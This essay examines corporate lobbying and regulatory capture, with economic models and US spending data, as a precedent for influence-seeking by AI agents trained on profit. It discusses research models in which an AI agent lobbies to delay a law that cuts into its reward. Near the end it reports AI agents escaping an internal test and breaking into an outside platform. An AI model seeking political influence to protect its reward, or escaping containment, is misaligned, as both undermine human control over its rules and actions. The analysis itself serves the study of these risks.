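# Corporate lobbying and regulatory capture as a precedent for influence-seeking by profit-rewarded AI agents

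## What does it mean to call corporate lobbying a precedent for AI?

Companies in the United States spend billions of dollars a year trying to shape the laws that apply to them, and a 2004 campaign shows how much they can gain. At the time, a US company owed tax on its foreign profits, at a top rate of 35%, only when it brought the money home, so many companies left it abroad. Congress was preparing to repeal an export subsidy that the World Trade Organization had ruled illegal. The repeal would leave the Treasury with about $50 billion, and companies competed to propose uses for it. More than fifty multinationals, including Apple, Eli Lilly and Intel, formed a coalition to ask for a one-time low rate on foreign earnings (Chen, Gunny and Ramanna, *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, 2014). Congress granted the request, and 843 corporations brought home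 $312 billion at a rate of 5.25%, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Repatriating Offshore Funds* (2011). Estimates of the tax saved range from about $32 for an extra dollar of lobbying to $220 per dollar in Alexander, Mazza and Scholz's *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*.

Firms do better when they earn more, and many have found that spending money on politics increases their earnings. Developers can now train AI agents, meaning AI systems that take a series of actions toward some end, by rewarding them for profit, and those agents may find the same thing. Corporate lobbying is not a binding precedent like a court ruling, but an observed case of what one kind of profit-seeker did, which may or may not be a guide to another kind. The comparison is older than today's AI systems. In *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively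 intelligent artificial creatures*, Kuipers (2012) described corporations as artificial agents living among us.

When a company uses AI to draft its letters to Congress, the company is the one seeking influence. *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023) was mostly about this kind of automation, but it also warned that, as AI systems grow more capable and act with less supervision, lobbying may be the first way in which AI influences public policy independently of what citizens intend. The precedent argument is about this second possibility, and it adds that the agent would seek influence because influence raises its own reward.

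### Lobbying, contributions, rents and capture

Lobbying is the attempt to influence legislators or officials directly, usually through paid professionals. The U.S. *Lobbying Disclosure Act* defines it more narrowly. A lobbying contact is an oral or written communication, made on behalf of a client, to a senior executive official or to a member or employee of Congress. It must concern a law, a rule, a federal contract or loan, or an appointment that needs the Senate's approval. A lobbyist is someone a client pays for more than one such contact and who spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. Committee testimony, published articles and written comments in a public proceeding do not count as lobbying contacts. A company can therefore do a lot to change a rule without lobbying in the legal sense.

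Researchers disagree about how firms influence officials through lobbying. On one account, lobbying is an exchange in which the firm offers something of value, such as campaign money or a future job, and gets a policy in return. On the other, the firm knows more about its business than the official does and supplies slanted facts and arguments. *Empirical Models of Lobbying* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2019) reports that economists have mostly studied exchange, while political scientists and sociologists have favoured information. It attributes the economists' leaning to a lack of data, because records of who told what to whom are very hard to find. The difference matters for AI because, on the informational account, an influence-seeker needs knowledge and access more than money.

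US law prohibits corporations from giving their own money to federal candidates (Caplin & Drysdale, *2025-2026 Federal Contribution Limits*). Companies instead work through political action committees (PACs). A PAC that supports several candidates may give each of them up to $5,000 per election in 2025–2026 (Federal Election Commission, *Contribution limits*). A super PAC may raise unlimited sums, including from corporations, but it may not give to candidates and must spend the money independently of their campaigns. According to Bombardini and Trebbi, lobbying spending was between $3 billion and $3.5 billion a year over the decade to 2019, compared with $200 million to $250 million in PAC donations to candidates. Super PACs narrow the gap, having raised about $1.5 billion in the 2018 election cycle.

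Firms often lobby to win a rent, which in economics means income above what a competitive market would pay. A steelmaker earns a rent when a tariff keeps out cheaper foreign steel and lets it charge more. Rent-seeking is spending resources to get such income without producing anything new. The 2004 tax holiday fits this description fairly well. The companies had already earned the profits, and Chen and colleagues point out that the time for bringing them home was so short that the companies are unlikely to have changed their real activities to benefit. Congress required the companies to spend the money on hiring, research and other investment at home, but it set up no way of tracking the money. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the fifteen companies that brought back the most money cut their US workforce by a net 20,931 jobs between 2004 and 2007. That count doesn't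 show what they would have done without the holiday, but it is hard to reconcile with the promise of new jobs.

Regulatory capture is something else again: a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates in place of the public. It need not involve bribes. Officials may depend on the industry for their facts, or hope to work in it later. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, critics said this of the Minerals Management Service, the federal agency in charge of offshore drilling, which had let BP and dozens of other companies drill in the Gulf of Mexico without first getting the permits that the law required to protect endangered species. The tax holiday was not capture in this sense. Congress wrote it, in the open, and exporters without much money abroad were lobbying for a different use of the same $50 billion. (They got a tax deduction of their own in the same Act.)

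### Influence as an instrumental goal

In writing on AI, an instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with some further goal, and influence over laws can be one. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), a paper on keeping AI agents open to human correction, illustrates this with a small model. An agent runs a factory that can make ten cars in each period, earning 2 for a petrol car and 1 for an electric car. At some point the people in the model decide that petrol cars are a mistake and press a button, which the paper likens to a new law against selling them. From then on, the agent loses 2 for each petrol car. The agent can also build nine cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for the button to be pressed earlier or later.

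Lobbying costs the agent 2 in each period, because it gives up one petrol car. Delaying the law by one period is worth 10, because ten petrol cars earn 20 and ten electric cars earn 10. So if the agent values later income as much as earlier income, it gains from lobbying whenever five periods of lobbying delay the law by more than one period. It would then have a reason to lobby even though nobody gave it a goal about laws, because the law interferes with its goal about cars.

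A later paper, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), uses a similar car factory and represents the agent's lobbying power as a number the researcher can adjust. It compares an ordinary agent with one whose reward includes a balancing term meant to make the agent safe to correct. In both papers the researcher put lobbying on the list of possible actions, so they clearly illustrate what an instrumental goal is but provide very little evidence about whether an agent that learns from experience would discover lobbying by itself.

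### Training an agent on profit, and telling it to earn

Developers often improve AI agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine what it does) to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The score, called the reward, can be almost anything a program can compute, including revenue or profit. An episode is the stretch of activity over which the program adds up the reward.

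*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes training a language model on profit to run a simulated firm that trades in perishable goods. Training starts from a saved moment in the firm's quarter, such as day 60, when a supplier has just run into trouble, and the model plays out the rest of the quarter four times. An attempt scores 1 if it ends with more profit than a reference run from the same moment, and 0 if it doesn't or if it crashes. In one case the reference run lost $3,632, so the agent could win by losing less. The procedure then compares the four attempts. If only one beat the reference, it counts for +3 and the others for −1 each, which makes the winner's choices more likely and the losers' choices less likely. If all four won, or all four lost, the group has no effect on the model's weights.

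The winning runs succeeded through ordinary good management, with more sales, less spoilage and fewer shortfalls. On a test it had not seen, the trained model did $1,489 better than the untrained one, but the standard error was $1,133, so the gain could well be chance. The untrained model had lost $5,984, so the firm still lost money under the trained one. Training changed the model's conduct more than its written reasoning. In that reasoning, the model recognised the effects of running out of stock about as often after training (85.6%) as before (84.7%), but after training it kept its commitments to protect customers more consistently.

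An agent that has merely been told to earn money is in a different position. Its weights don't change, and the aim can be removed by deleting it from the instructions. Many tests of AI in business also leave the weights unchanged. *Business Arena* (2026) put 15 leading models in charge of a simulated business and ranked them on final net worth, and *KiranaBench* (2026) did much the same with a neighbourhood shop and its profit. Researchers learn from the scores, but the models aren't trained on them, so a model that ruins the shop in *KiranaBench* is the same model the next day.

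A developer may both train an agent on profit and instruct it to make a profit. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that training builds responses to incentives into a model's weights, but that a competent agent will also respond to incentives it meets while working, such as fines or subsidies. An agent that was only instructed to make a profit might therefore notice that a more favorable rule would help it do so. If it acted on that, the cause would be its instructions and how its earlier training led it to interpret them, so the parallel with a firm that depends on profit to survive would be looser.

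### The argument, step by step

Set out in order, the argument from corporate lobbying runs like this:

1. Firms live by profit: owners gain when it rises, and managers' pay and jobs tend to follow it.
2. Influence over the rules raises profit, whatever the firm sells.
3. Firms therefore spend money to gain influence.
4. An AI agent whose training rewards profit faces the same payoff, because favourable rules would raise its reward too.
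5. So such an agent will tend to seek influence.

Steps 1 to 3 are about firms, and economists and political scientists can test them against more than two decades of US disclosure records. Steps 4 and 5 are about AI, where the record is short and most of the evidence would have to come from experiments. A reader can accept steps 1 to 4 without accepting step 5, which is a prediction about what AI agents will do. The corporate record would then show that firms can gain influence and profit from it, which is a reason to look for influence-seeking in AI agents.

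Pay contracts and shareholder behaviour bear on step 1 because managers have interests of their own. Chen and colleagues note that some corporate political spending may be consumption by managers, who spend the firm's money on politics for reasons other than its profit. If much lobbying were of that kind, we would learn less from the firms' record about profit as a reward and more about the people who run firms.

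The best evidence for step 2 would be measurements of what particular firms gained from particular rules. These are scarce because benefits usually arrive slowly and indirectly. Bombardini and Trebbi add that a firm often lobbies to stop a change, in which case success leaves the law unchanged. The phrase "whatever the firm sells" needs separate evidence from many industries. The 2004 coalition is suggestive because its members sold cigarettes, medicines and computers and all wanted the same thing. But they were united by holding money abroad, and firms without money abroad asked for something else.

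The "therefore" in Step 3 is a causal claim, so the evidence has to show why firms spent money as well as that they spent it. Lobbying reports record who paid, how much, and on which issues, but not why. To establish the cause, researchers need cases in which the value of influence changed for some outside reason, so they can check whether spending changed with it. The sudden appearance of $50 billion in 2004 was such a change, and several groups of firms responded at once.

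Whether an agent faces "the same payoff" (step 4) depends on details of its training that a developer could look up. One is whether the reward keeps growing with profit or stops at a threshold, as it does in the simulated firm above, where beating the reference by a dollar earns the same reward as beating it by a thousand. Another is the length of the episode, since a law that takes two years to pass cannot raise a reward calculated at the end of the quarter. The agent must also have some way to reach the people who make the rules, either in training or afterwards.

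Testing step 5 requires comparing two copies of one model, one of them further trained on profit, in a setting where writing to an official is possible and would be profitable. If only the profit-trained copy wrote, that would support the step. If both did, the cause would be unclear, because a language model's training data includes a great deal about how businesses behave, and the model may lobby simply because businesses do.

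## Why would an organisation rewarded on profit spend money on politics?

A firm that lobbies, much like one that advertises, spends money now for a better chance of a gain later. The gain from lobbying is the value of a favourable rule. Suppose a tariff would be worth $100 million to a steelmaker. If another $1 million of lobbying would raise the chance of the tariff from 30% to 33%, the extra chance is worth $3 million and the steelmaker should spend the money. If it would raise the chance by only half a percentage point, worth $500,000, the steelmaker should stop. In symbols, let p(x) be the chance of getting a rule worth V after spending x, and p′(x) the amount by which one more dollar raises that chance. The firm should spend until p′(x) × V = 1.

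A firm maximises its profit from lobbying by spending until the last dollar earns back exactly one dollar. The earlier dollars earned more, so it can have a very high average return on lobbying and still be right not to spend more. The best amount can be zero for a firm that has little to gain from a rule or no way of affecting it, so the pursuit of profit doesn't by itself imply that every firm will lobby.

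The rule also implies that an organisation will spend more on lobbying when it has more to gain. De Figueiredo and Silverman, whose work Bombardini and Trebbi review, found this among US universities, which lobby Congress for grants set aside for them by name. Universities keep part of each grant to cover general running costs, and those that kept a larger share spent more on lobbying. Universities aren't run for profit, so the incentive to lobby comes from having a stake in the decision, and profit is only one kind of stake.

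### Tullock's contest

In the 1960s the economist Gordon Tullock tried to explain why monopoly, which economists had long denounced, appeared to cause so little loss in the United States. One study had put the loss at 0.07% of national product and another at 0.01%. In *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, Tullock (2003) recalls concluding that firms use up much of their monopoly profit in getting the monopoly. A firm will spend $99 to force its competitors out if doing so brings a monopoly profit of $100, and its accounts will then show a profit of only $1.

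In that example the firm knows that $99 will be enough, but firms that lobby usually have rivals and can't be sure of winning. Tullock's *Efficient Rent Seeking* (2001, first published in 1980) also warned against assuming that rivals always spend as much in total as the prize is worth. His model works like a raffle. If one firm spends x and its rival spends y, the firm wins with probability x/(x+y), its share of the total spending. The higher spender may still lose, because the politician may have other considerations or may not be able to tell exactly who has offered more.

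Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2*, set out the solution for two equal rivals. The firm's expected profit is

V × x/(x+y) − x.

One more dollar raises its chance of winning by y/(x+y)², so by the investment rule it stops spending when V × y/(x+y)² = 1. By the same rule, the rival stops when V × x/(x+y)² = 1. Both conditions hold only if x = y. Substituting x for y gives V/(4x) = 1, so x = V/4.

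For a prize of $100 million, each firm spends $25 million. Economists call this an equilibrium because neither firm can do better by changing its spending alone. If one firm spent $26 million, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to about 51% (26/51), adding $980,000 to its expected winnings but costing $1 million. If it spent $24 million, it would save $1 million but lose $1.02 million in expected winnings.

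Both firms are worse off than if neither had lobbied. Each has the same even chance of winning as if the politician had tossed a coin, but they have spent $50 million between them, so each expects to come out $25 million ahead instead of $50 million. Both would gain from a ban on lobbying, but neither would gain by stopping alone.

Economists measure this loss by rent dissipation, which Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2022), in *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests*, define as the total cost of seeking a rent divided by its value. It is one half in the example, and it goes up as more rivals join. According to the formula in Corchón's *The theory of contests*, a survey of this literature, each of n equal rivals spends (n−1)/n² of the prize. For the $100 million prize that gives:

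| Equal rivals | Each spends | All spend | Each expects to gain, after costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $25.0m | $50.0m | $25.0m |
| 3 | $22.2m | $66.7m | $11.1m |
| 5 | $16.0m | $80.0m | $4.0m |
| 10 | $9.0m | $90.0m | $1.0m |

With ten rivals, the contest comes close to Tullock's firm that spends $99 to get $100.

Laboratory experiments give some evidence that people behave like this. In an experiment by Millner and Pratt, reported by Baye and colleagues, pairs of subjects competed for a prize of $8. The raffle formula implies that each subject should spend $2, which together is 50% of the prize. On average they spent $2.24 each, or 56% together. Millner and Pratt also ran a version in which a lead in spending counted for much more, with winning chances based on the cubes of the two sums. The same algebra then gives $6 each, or $12 for an $8 prize, which cannot be right because either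 player would do better to spend nothing. Baye and colleagues proved that in any equilibrium of this game, the rivals' combined spending is on average no more than the prize. The subjects spent an average of $3.34 each, or 84% of the prize together.

### When the sides are unequal

Real lobbying contests are rarely even. Suppose one firm's dollars count three times as much as its rival's, perhaps because its lobbyist used to work for the committee's chairman. Its chance of winning is then 3x/(3x+y). The same calculation as before shows that each firm spends $18.75 million and the favoured firm wins three times in four. After costs, the favoured firm expects to gain $56.25 million and its rival $6.25 million. Together they spend $37.5 million, less than the $50 million the equal firms spent, because an extra dollar changes a firm's chance of winning by less when the contest is lopsided.

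Corchón shows as a general result that two rivals with the same stake and the same costs spend the same amount, however much the process favours one of them. I think this is a problem for anyone who infers influence from lobbying records, since the two firms' reports would look identical.

Rivals may also value the same rule differently. If a rule is worth $100 million to one firm and $50 million to the other, the first spends $22.2 million, the second spends $11.1 million, and the first wins two times in three. A firm with a small enough stake should stay out. When two firms are already spending $25 million each, a third firm that spends $1 million has about a 2% chance of winning, so the spending is worthwhile only if the firm values the rule at more than about $50 million.

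The same calculation applies to defensive lobbying, in which a firm tries to keep a rule it already has, because avoiding a $100 million loss is worth as much as gaining $100 million. Tullock compared this to theft, where thieves invest in stealing and owners invest in stopping them. A firm defending a $100 million rule against an equal rival spends $25 million and loses half the time. After lobbying costs, its expected value falls from $100 million to $25 million, but it would do worse by not fighting, since the rival could then win for almost nothing.

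A monopolist defending its legal protection often has more at stake than a challenger, because it would lose a monopoly profit while the challenger would gain only a share of a competitive market. If the monopolist has $100 million at stake and the challenger $50 million, the monopolist spends twice as much and usually wins, so the law doesn't change.

Taken literally, the raffle formula also implies that a firm with no opponent is certain to win if it spends one dollar. Bombardini and Trebbi describe a study of US energy policy in which Kang changed the formula so that an unopposed proposal can still fail.

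### Why small groups organise and large ones don't

So far each side has acted as one body, but many rules help or hurt large numbers of people who would have to organise first. Suppose a rule gives five producers $20 million each and costs ten million customers $10 each. Each side has $100 million at stake, so if both acted as single firms they would spend $25 million each. The customers won't spend that much, because $10 hardly repays the trouble of finding out about the rule. Any customer can also leave the campaign to others and still benefit if it succeeds, which economists call free-riding. The producers are tempted to free-ride too, but each has $20 million at stake, and five firms can easily see which of them hasn't paid.

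The economist Mancur Olson made this argument in 1965. It fits the 2004 tax holiday, which a coalition of multinationals won at the expense of taxpayers in general.

Corchón's survey shows that Olson's claim that smaller groups spend more in total depends on the kind of prize. Some rules, such as a law protecting the environment, benefit every member in full, however large the group. If members give voluntarily and find each further contribution harder to make, the larger group then spends more in total, although each of its members gives less. When members have to divide the prize, each gets a smaller share in a larger group. Esteban and Ray found that, if members divide the whole prize, the smaller group spends more as long as the cost of effort rises less steeply than the square of effort. Subsidies and tax breaks are mostly money that firms divide among themselves, so Olson's claim is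 more plausible for business lobbying than for politics in general.

### Paying a government that also cares about voters

*Protection for Sale* (Grossman and Helpman, 1994) models a government that values both campaign contributions and the welfare of voters, whereas Tullock's politician does little more than draw a lottery winner. Each organised industry offers a schedule of contributions, with an amount for each possible tariff. The government then chooses the policy that maximises C + a × W, where C is total contributions, W is public welfare in dollars, and a is the weight it puts on welfare.

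Suppose a steel tariff would give steelmakers $30 million and cost everyone else $40 million, a net loss of $10 million. If the government values a dollar of public welfare as much as a dollar of contributions (a = 1), it needs at least $10 million in contributions to make up for the loss. The steelmakers can pay that and keep $20 million. The price depends on the harm the tariff does rather than its value to the steelmakers, which is one reason a valuable favour might be cheap.

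If a is 5, the government needs $50 million and there is no deal on that tariff. There may be a deal on a lower one, because the net loss falls faster than the steelmakers' gain. A tariff half as high might give them $14 million and cost everyone else $16.5 million. The net loss is then $2.5 million, so the government needs $12.5 million, which the steelmakers can afford. If carmakers, who buy steel, are also organised, they can offer the government money not to impose a tariff, and the steelmakers will have to pay more.

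Goldberg and Maggi (1997), in a paper also titled *Protection for Sale*, tested the model against US trade protection in 1983. The pattern across industries was consistent with the model, but they estimated that the government put between 50 and 88 times as much weight on welfare as on contributions. At that rate, a tariff with a net cost to the public of $1 million would take at least $50 million in contributions. Either the government was much harder to buy than its critics supposed, or industries were getting their tariffs in some other way. The model also implies that industries without a lobby should do worse than under free trade, for example because competing imports are subsidised, but in the data they get some protection too. Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2008), in *Is Protection Really for Sale?*, concluded that researchers needed to extend the standard approach to test the model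 convincingly. The model is more useful for explaining how firms could buy policy than for measuring how much they buy.

The model compares whole industries, so it can't explain why concentrated industries, those with a few large firms, tend to get more protection. Bombardini argues in a solo paper that the model can explain this if individual firms decide whether to lobby. This fits the investment rule, since a large firm may gain enough from a tariff to pay for lobbying by itself.

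### Lobbying without a purchase

In informational models, the firm tries to influence the official with information rather than payment. It might tell her how much a new safety rule would cost. She knows the firm has a reason to exaggerate, so the difficulty is explaining why she would listen at all.

One answer comes from models of "cheap talk", in which making a claim costs nothing. Suppose a rule would cost a firm between $0 and $100 million, with every value equally likely. An official would like to give the firm relief equal to the true cost, and the firm would like $10 million more than that. If she believed exact figures, the firm would always add $10 million, so she can't believe them. She can believe a rougher statement that the cost is "low" (under $30 million) or "high" (over $30 million). She then gives relief equal to the middle of the range, which is $15 million for "low" and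 $65 million for "high". A firm whose true cost is $30 million wants $40 million, which is equally far from both amounts, so it has no reason to lie. Firms with lower costs prefer to say "low", and firms with higher costs prefer to say "high".

If the firm wanted only $5 million more than the official thought right, it could credibly distinguish three ranges. If it wanted at least $25 million more, she could learn nothing from it. The closer their aims, the more the firm can tell her. Bombardini and Trebbi add that an official learns more from two groups with opposite biases than from one.

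Spending money can also make a claim believable. In costly lobbying models, a firm that faces a small loss wouldn't pay for a large campaign, so the campaign is evidence that the loss is large. The official needn't receive any of the money. In a model by the political theorist Austen-Smith, groups make contributions to get a meeting, and the payment gives the official a rough idea of what they want. A contribution can therefore appear in the records next to a favourable vote even though it bought only a hearing.

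Hall and Deardorff (2006) also explain lobbying without persuasion, treating it as a subsidy. In their account, legislators lack the time and staff to pursue all their aims. Lobbyists supply research and other help to legislators who agree with them, so that those legislators can do more of what they already wanted to do.

### Who lobbies, and whom they approach

If lobbying is a purchase, the lobbyists should be the organised groups with the most at stake. They should approach officials who have power over the rule and whose decision a payment could change, which excludes allies who would vote their way anyway. If lobbying is persuasion, the lobbyists should be those who know something useful, and they should approach undecided officials who share enough of their outlook to believe them. If lobbying is a subsidy, the lobbyists should be groups with staff and expertise to spare, and they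 should spend most of their time with allies.

Lobbyists seem to lobby friendly legislators, a pattern Hall and Deardorff set out to explain. This counts against the view that lobbying simply buys legislators' support, but it doesn't rule out persuasion. Schnakenberg has argued that a friendly legislator can use the lobbyist's information to persuade less friendly colleagues.

With regulators, an industry may instead focus its lobbying on opponents. In the model in Groll and O'Halloran's *Delegation and Lobbying* (2025), an agency proposes a rule and the industry then pushes back with testimony, analyses or lawsuits, spending less if the agency's views are close to its own. If resisting the industry is burdensome enough for the agency, it proposes what the industry wants from the start and the industry doesn't have to lobby at all, so an absence of lobbying can mean that the industry already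 has the rule it wants.

Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) tested whether lobbyists deal mainly in expertise or in access by tracking what they did when members of Congress changed committees. Lobbyists who sold expertise should have kept to their subjects, but Bombardini and Trebbi's review reports that many followed the politicians they knew to new ones. The premium that experts earned also didn't rise when their subject became more important in Congress. Clients did pay something for expertise, but access seems to have mattered more. That fits both buying favours and helping friends, because both depend on knowing the politician.

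## Which firms lobby, for what, and when do they start?

*Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Richter, 2013) reports that only about 10% of publicly traded American firms lobby the federal government in their own name, and that large firms are more likely to do so than small ones. Researchers have found the same pattern in many industries, in other developed countries and among universities.

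Some of the other 90% lobby through a trade association. The association must report its lobbying spending, but its members generally don't have to report their fees, so the national total can include a small firm's money even if the firm doesn't appear in the records. Groups like the US Chamber of Commerce may exist because lobbying alone is difficult, according to LSE's *The largest firms do the most lobbying* (2015).

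De Figueiredo and Richter report that corporations and trade associations account for more than 84% of interest group spending on federal lobbying, while membership groups formed around an issue or an ideology account for 2%. Business and professional groups made up only 54% of those lobbying on 98 randomly selected issues before Congress between 1999 and 2001, so they probably spent more per group than the others.

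Federal lobbying spending passed $5 billion a year for the first time in 2025. OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, put the total at $5.08 billion, up 11% on 2024 after inflation (Sullivan and Ngo, 2026, *Lobbying firms took in a record $5 billion in 2025*). The money came from 15,768 organisations, an average of about $322,000 each. Bloomberg Government counted a total of $5.3 billion.

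Companies still give far less to candidates than they spend on lobbying. Corporate PACs gave congressional candidates $152.6 million in the two-year 2024 election cycle, or about $76 million a year, according to Ballotpedia's *Political action committee contributions to congressional candidates*. PACs of every kind gave about $226 million a year, less than a twentieth of what organisations spent on lobbying in 2025. Super PACs haven't closed that gap. Public Citizen's *New Report Exposes Unprecedented Corporate Spending in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) puts corporate spending on those elections at a record $646 million, about an eighth of one year's spending on lobbying.

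Corporate PACs also favour incumbents. Among Democrats running for the Senate in 2023–2024, they gave $7.1 million to sitting senators and $16,950 to challengers, according to the FEC's *PAC Contributions to Candidates* (2025). This pattern fits a firm seeking access to current senators better than one trying to change who holds the seats.

### What firms want from government

Step 2 of the precedent argument holds that influence raises profit whatever the firm sells. If so, firms in very different businesses should want different things from government and use similar means to get them. US firms have sought at least seven kinds of favour:

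- Lower taxes. The multinationals that won the 2004 tax holiday are one example. Lobbying reports on taxation rose by 20% between 2024 and 2025, by Bloomberg Government's count.
- Tariffs, or relief from them. Reports on trade rose by 42% over the same period, as President Trump's tariffs unsettled importers and manufacturers. A lobbyist at the firm Akin said that chief executives had begun phoning about trade themselves, in Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*.
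- Subsidies. The exporters who lobbied in 2004 were about to lose one, and got their own tax deduction.
- Government contracts. General Atomics makes the MQ-9 drone. The top recipients of its campaign money in the 2024 cycle included the chairman of the House subcommittee on defence spending, according to OpenSecrets.
- Lighter enforcement. In September 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Binance hired a firm to lobby the White House on subjects including "executive relief". A month later Trump pardoned Binance's founder, who had pleaded guilty in 2023 to enabling money laundering. The timing doesn't prove that the lobbying produced the pardon.
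- Barriers to entry. Some rules shut rivals out, or cost them more than they cost the firm that wants the rule. Limits on exporting advanced chips to China make it harder for Chinese companies to develop AI, whatever the reason for the limits. The AI developer Anthropic competes with those companies and the chipmaker Nvidia could sell to them. Both lobbied on export controls in 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026).
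- Keeping a rule as it is. The drug makers' trade association, PhRMA, opposes a plan to tie US drug prices to lower prices abroad. It spent more than $12.2 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *PhRMA Lobbying Remains Near Record High, PBMs Drop* (2026).

These aims have little in common, which supports the idea that influence is useful for many purposes. The list doesn't show how useful influence is, because a firm may not get what it lobbies for. De Figueiredo and Richter advise reading studies of lobbying's effects critically, since it is very hard to isolate what the lobbying caused.

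There is better evidence that organisations spend more when more depends on a decision. De Figueiredo and Richter cite research finding that interest groups in 38 states spent 19% more on lobbying during budget periods. This is fairly good evidence that the higher stakes cause the extra spending, because lobbyists don't set the budget calendar.

Drug companies show the same tendency. Bristol Myers Squibb raised its lobbying spending by 84%, to more than $10 million, as its anti-clotting drug Eliquis became subject to a 56% discount for patients in Medicare's drug plans, KNSI reported from OpenSecrets data. AstraZeneca, which faced a 68% price cut on its diabetes drug Farxiga, raised its spending by more than 55%, to nearly $5.8 million.

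### The cost of starting

Those drug companies were already lobbying, but a firm that has never lobbied may respond differently to the same threat. Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra investigated why in *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (2014). Using data on US firms from 1998 to 2006, they found that few firms lobby, that those that do are mostly large, and that a firm that lobbies in one year usually lobbies in the next. De Figueiredo and Richter, citing an earlier version of the paper, put the chance of continuing at 92%.

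If a random 10% of firms lobbied each year, only 10% of this year's lobbying firms would lobby again next year. The actual figure is 92%, which also implies that few firms start lobbying in any given year. Out of 1,000 publicly traded firms, about 100 lobby, and 8 of those stop in a given year. For the number to stay at 100, 8 of the other 900 must start, which is less than 1%.

The same firms may lobby every year because their reasons for lobbying don't change, such as being large or doing business in a heavily regulated industry. Start-up costs may also keep firms that already lobby going and the others out. A firm that has never lobbied may have to find good lobbyists, work out which officials matter for its business and get to know them. Kerr and colleagues built a statistical model of each firm's decision whether to lobby, and found significant evidence that start-up costs help to explain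 the persistence.

Such a cost can keep firms out. Suppose starting to lobby costs $500,000 once, and each year of lobbying costs $200,000. If a year's lobbying on some issue would bring an expected gain of $400,000, a firm that already lobbies should take it on, since it expects to net $200,000. A newcomer would spend $700,000 to gain $400,000, so it should start only if it expects an issue like this every year for at least three years.

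Kerr and colleagues then studied a change in the law that gave many firms a new reason to lobby at once. The H-1B visa lets US employers hire skilled foreign workers, and Congress caps the number of new visas each year. When legislation on the cap expired, firms that depended on these workers had more to gain from lobbying on immigration. They report that affected firms that already lobbied switched from other issues to immigration, while affected firms that did not already lobby did not start.

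This suggests that firms can reuse their lobbying capacity. A firm that has hired lobbyists and met officials to discuss a tax bill can send the same people to discuss visas. Like money, this capacity fits the idea of an instrumental goal, because a firm can benefit from having it before knowing what it will be needed for.

The H-1B evidence comes from one episode, though. The firms already lobbying were mostly large, so they may have responded partly because they had more to gain from the visas. Some of the other firms may have left the lobbying to a trade association.

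Some of the capacity to lobby also belongs to the lobbyists, so a firm that pays them for access can lose it when their contacts leave office. De Figueiredo and Richter describe a study that found the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a senator fell by 23% after the senator lost an election or retired.

Start-up costs also limit step 3 of the argument, that firms spend money to gain influence because it pays. That step applies only to firms that are large enough, or expect to need influence often enough, to justify those costs. Other firms may still affect policy by paying dues to an association, but they don't build their own lobbying capacity.

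### AI companies in Washington

Several leading AI companies have started lobbying recently enough for the public record to cover their first years. Anthropic began in 2023, according to Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. That year both Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, spent less than $300,000, according to PowerMap (2026). Their spending on federal lobbying has since grown several times over, and so has Nvidia's:

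| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Nvidia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $1.76m | $0.72m | $0.64m |
| 2025 | nearly $3m | $3.1m | $4.9m or $6m |
| 2026, first quarter | $1.0m | $1.6m | under $2m |
| 2026, second quarter | $1.2m | $1.97m | $1.25m |
| 2026, third quarter | $1.53m | $2.11m | $2.15m |

The figures for the third quarter of 2026 come from Infobae (2026), which also gives Nvidia's total for 2024. The figures for the first two quarters come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). PowerMap is an unofficial site, but its 2024 totals for OpenAI and Anthropic fit the growth rates that Bloomberg Government reported for 2025.

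Nvidia's figures aren't strictly comparable with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, because Nvidia reports its spending under a definition in the tax code and the other two use the one in the lobbying law. Published totals for Nvidia also differ. DeepLearning.AI's *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives $4.9 million for 2025, and Infobae gives $6 million. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the government watchdog group POGO, puts the three companies' combined spending in the third quarter of 2026 at about $7.5 million, but the amounts in their filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods. But different definitions alone wouldn't produce different totals from the same filings, so the growth in Nvidia's spending is more certain than the exact amount.

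These sums are still small for the technology industry. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), slightly more than the other three together.

The companies have had more reason to lobby as the government has taken more interest in AI. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half meant to reduce harms from the technology. Anthropic spent the first quarter of 2026 in a dispute with the Pentagon over acceptable uses of its models in classified work. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI's lobbying that quarter covered cybersecurity assessments of advanced models and oversight of their safety. The Federal Trade Commission has sent both companies civil subpoenas about safety incidents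 and privacy.

The companies have also grown, and larger firms lobby more, so the stakes may not explain all of the rise. Nvidia's market value rose about fivefold between the end of 2023 and October 2026. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, its lobbying spending over a full year would be about thirteen times its 2024 total, so growth in size doesn't seem to explain the whole increase. However, Nvidia had spent very little on lobbying before, and a firm that is just starting to lobby will show fast growth whatever the stakes.

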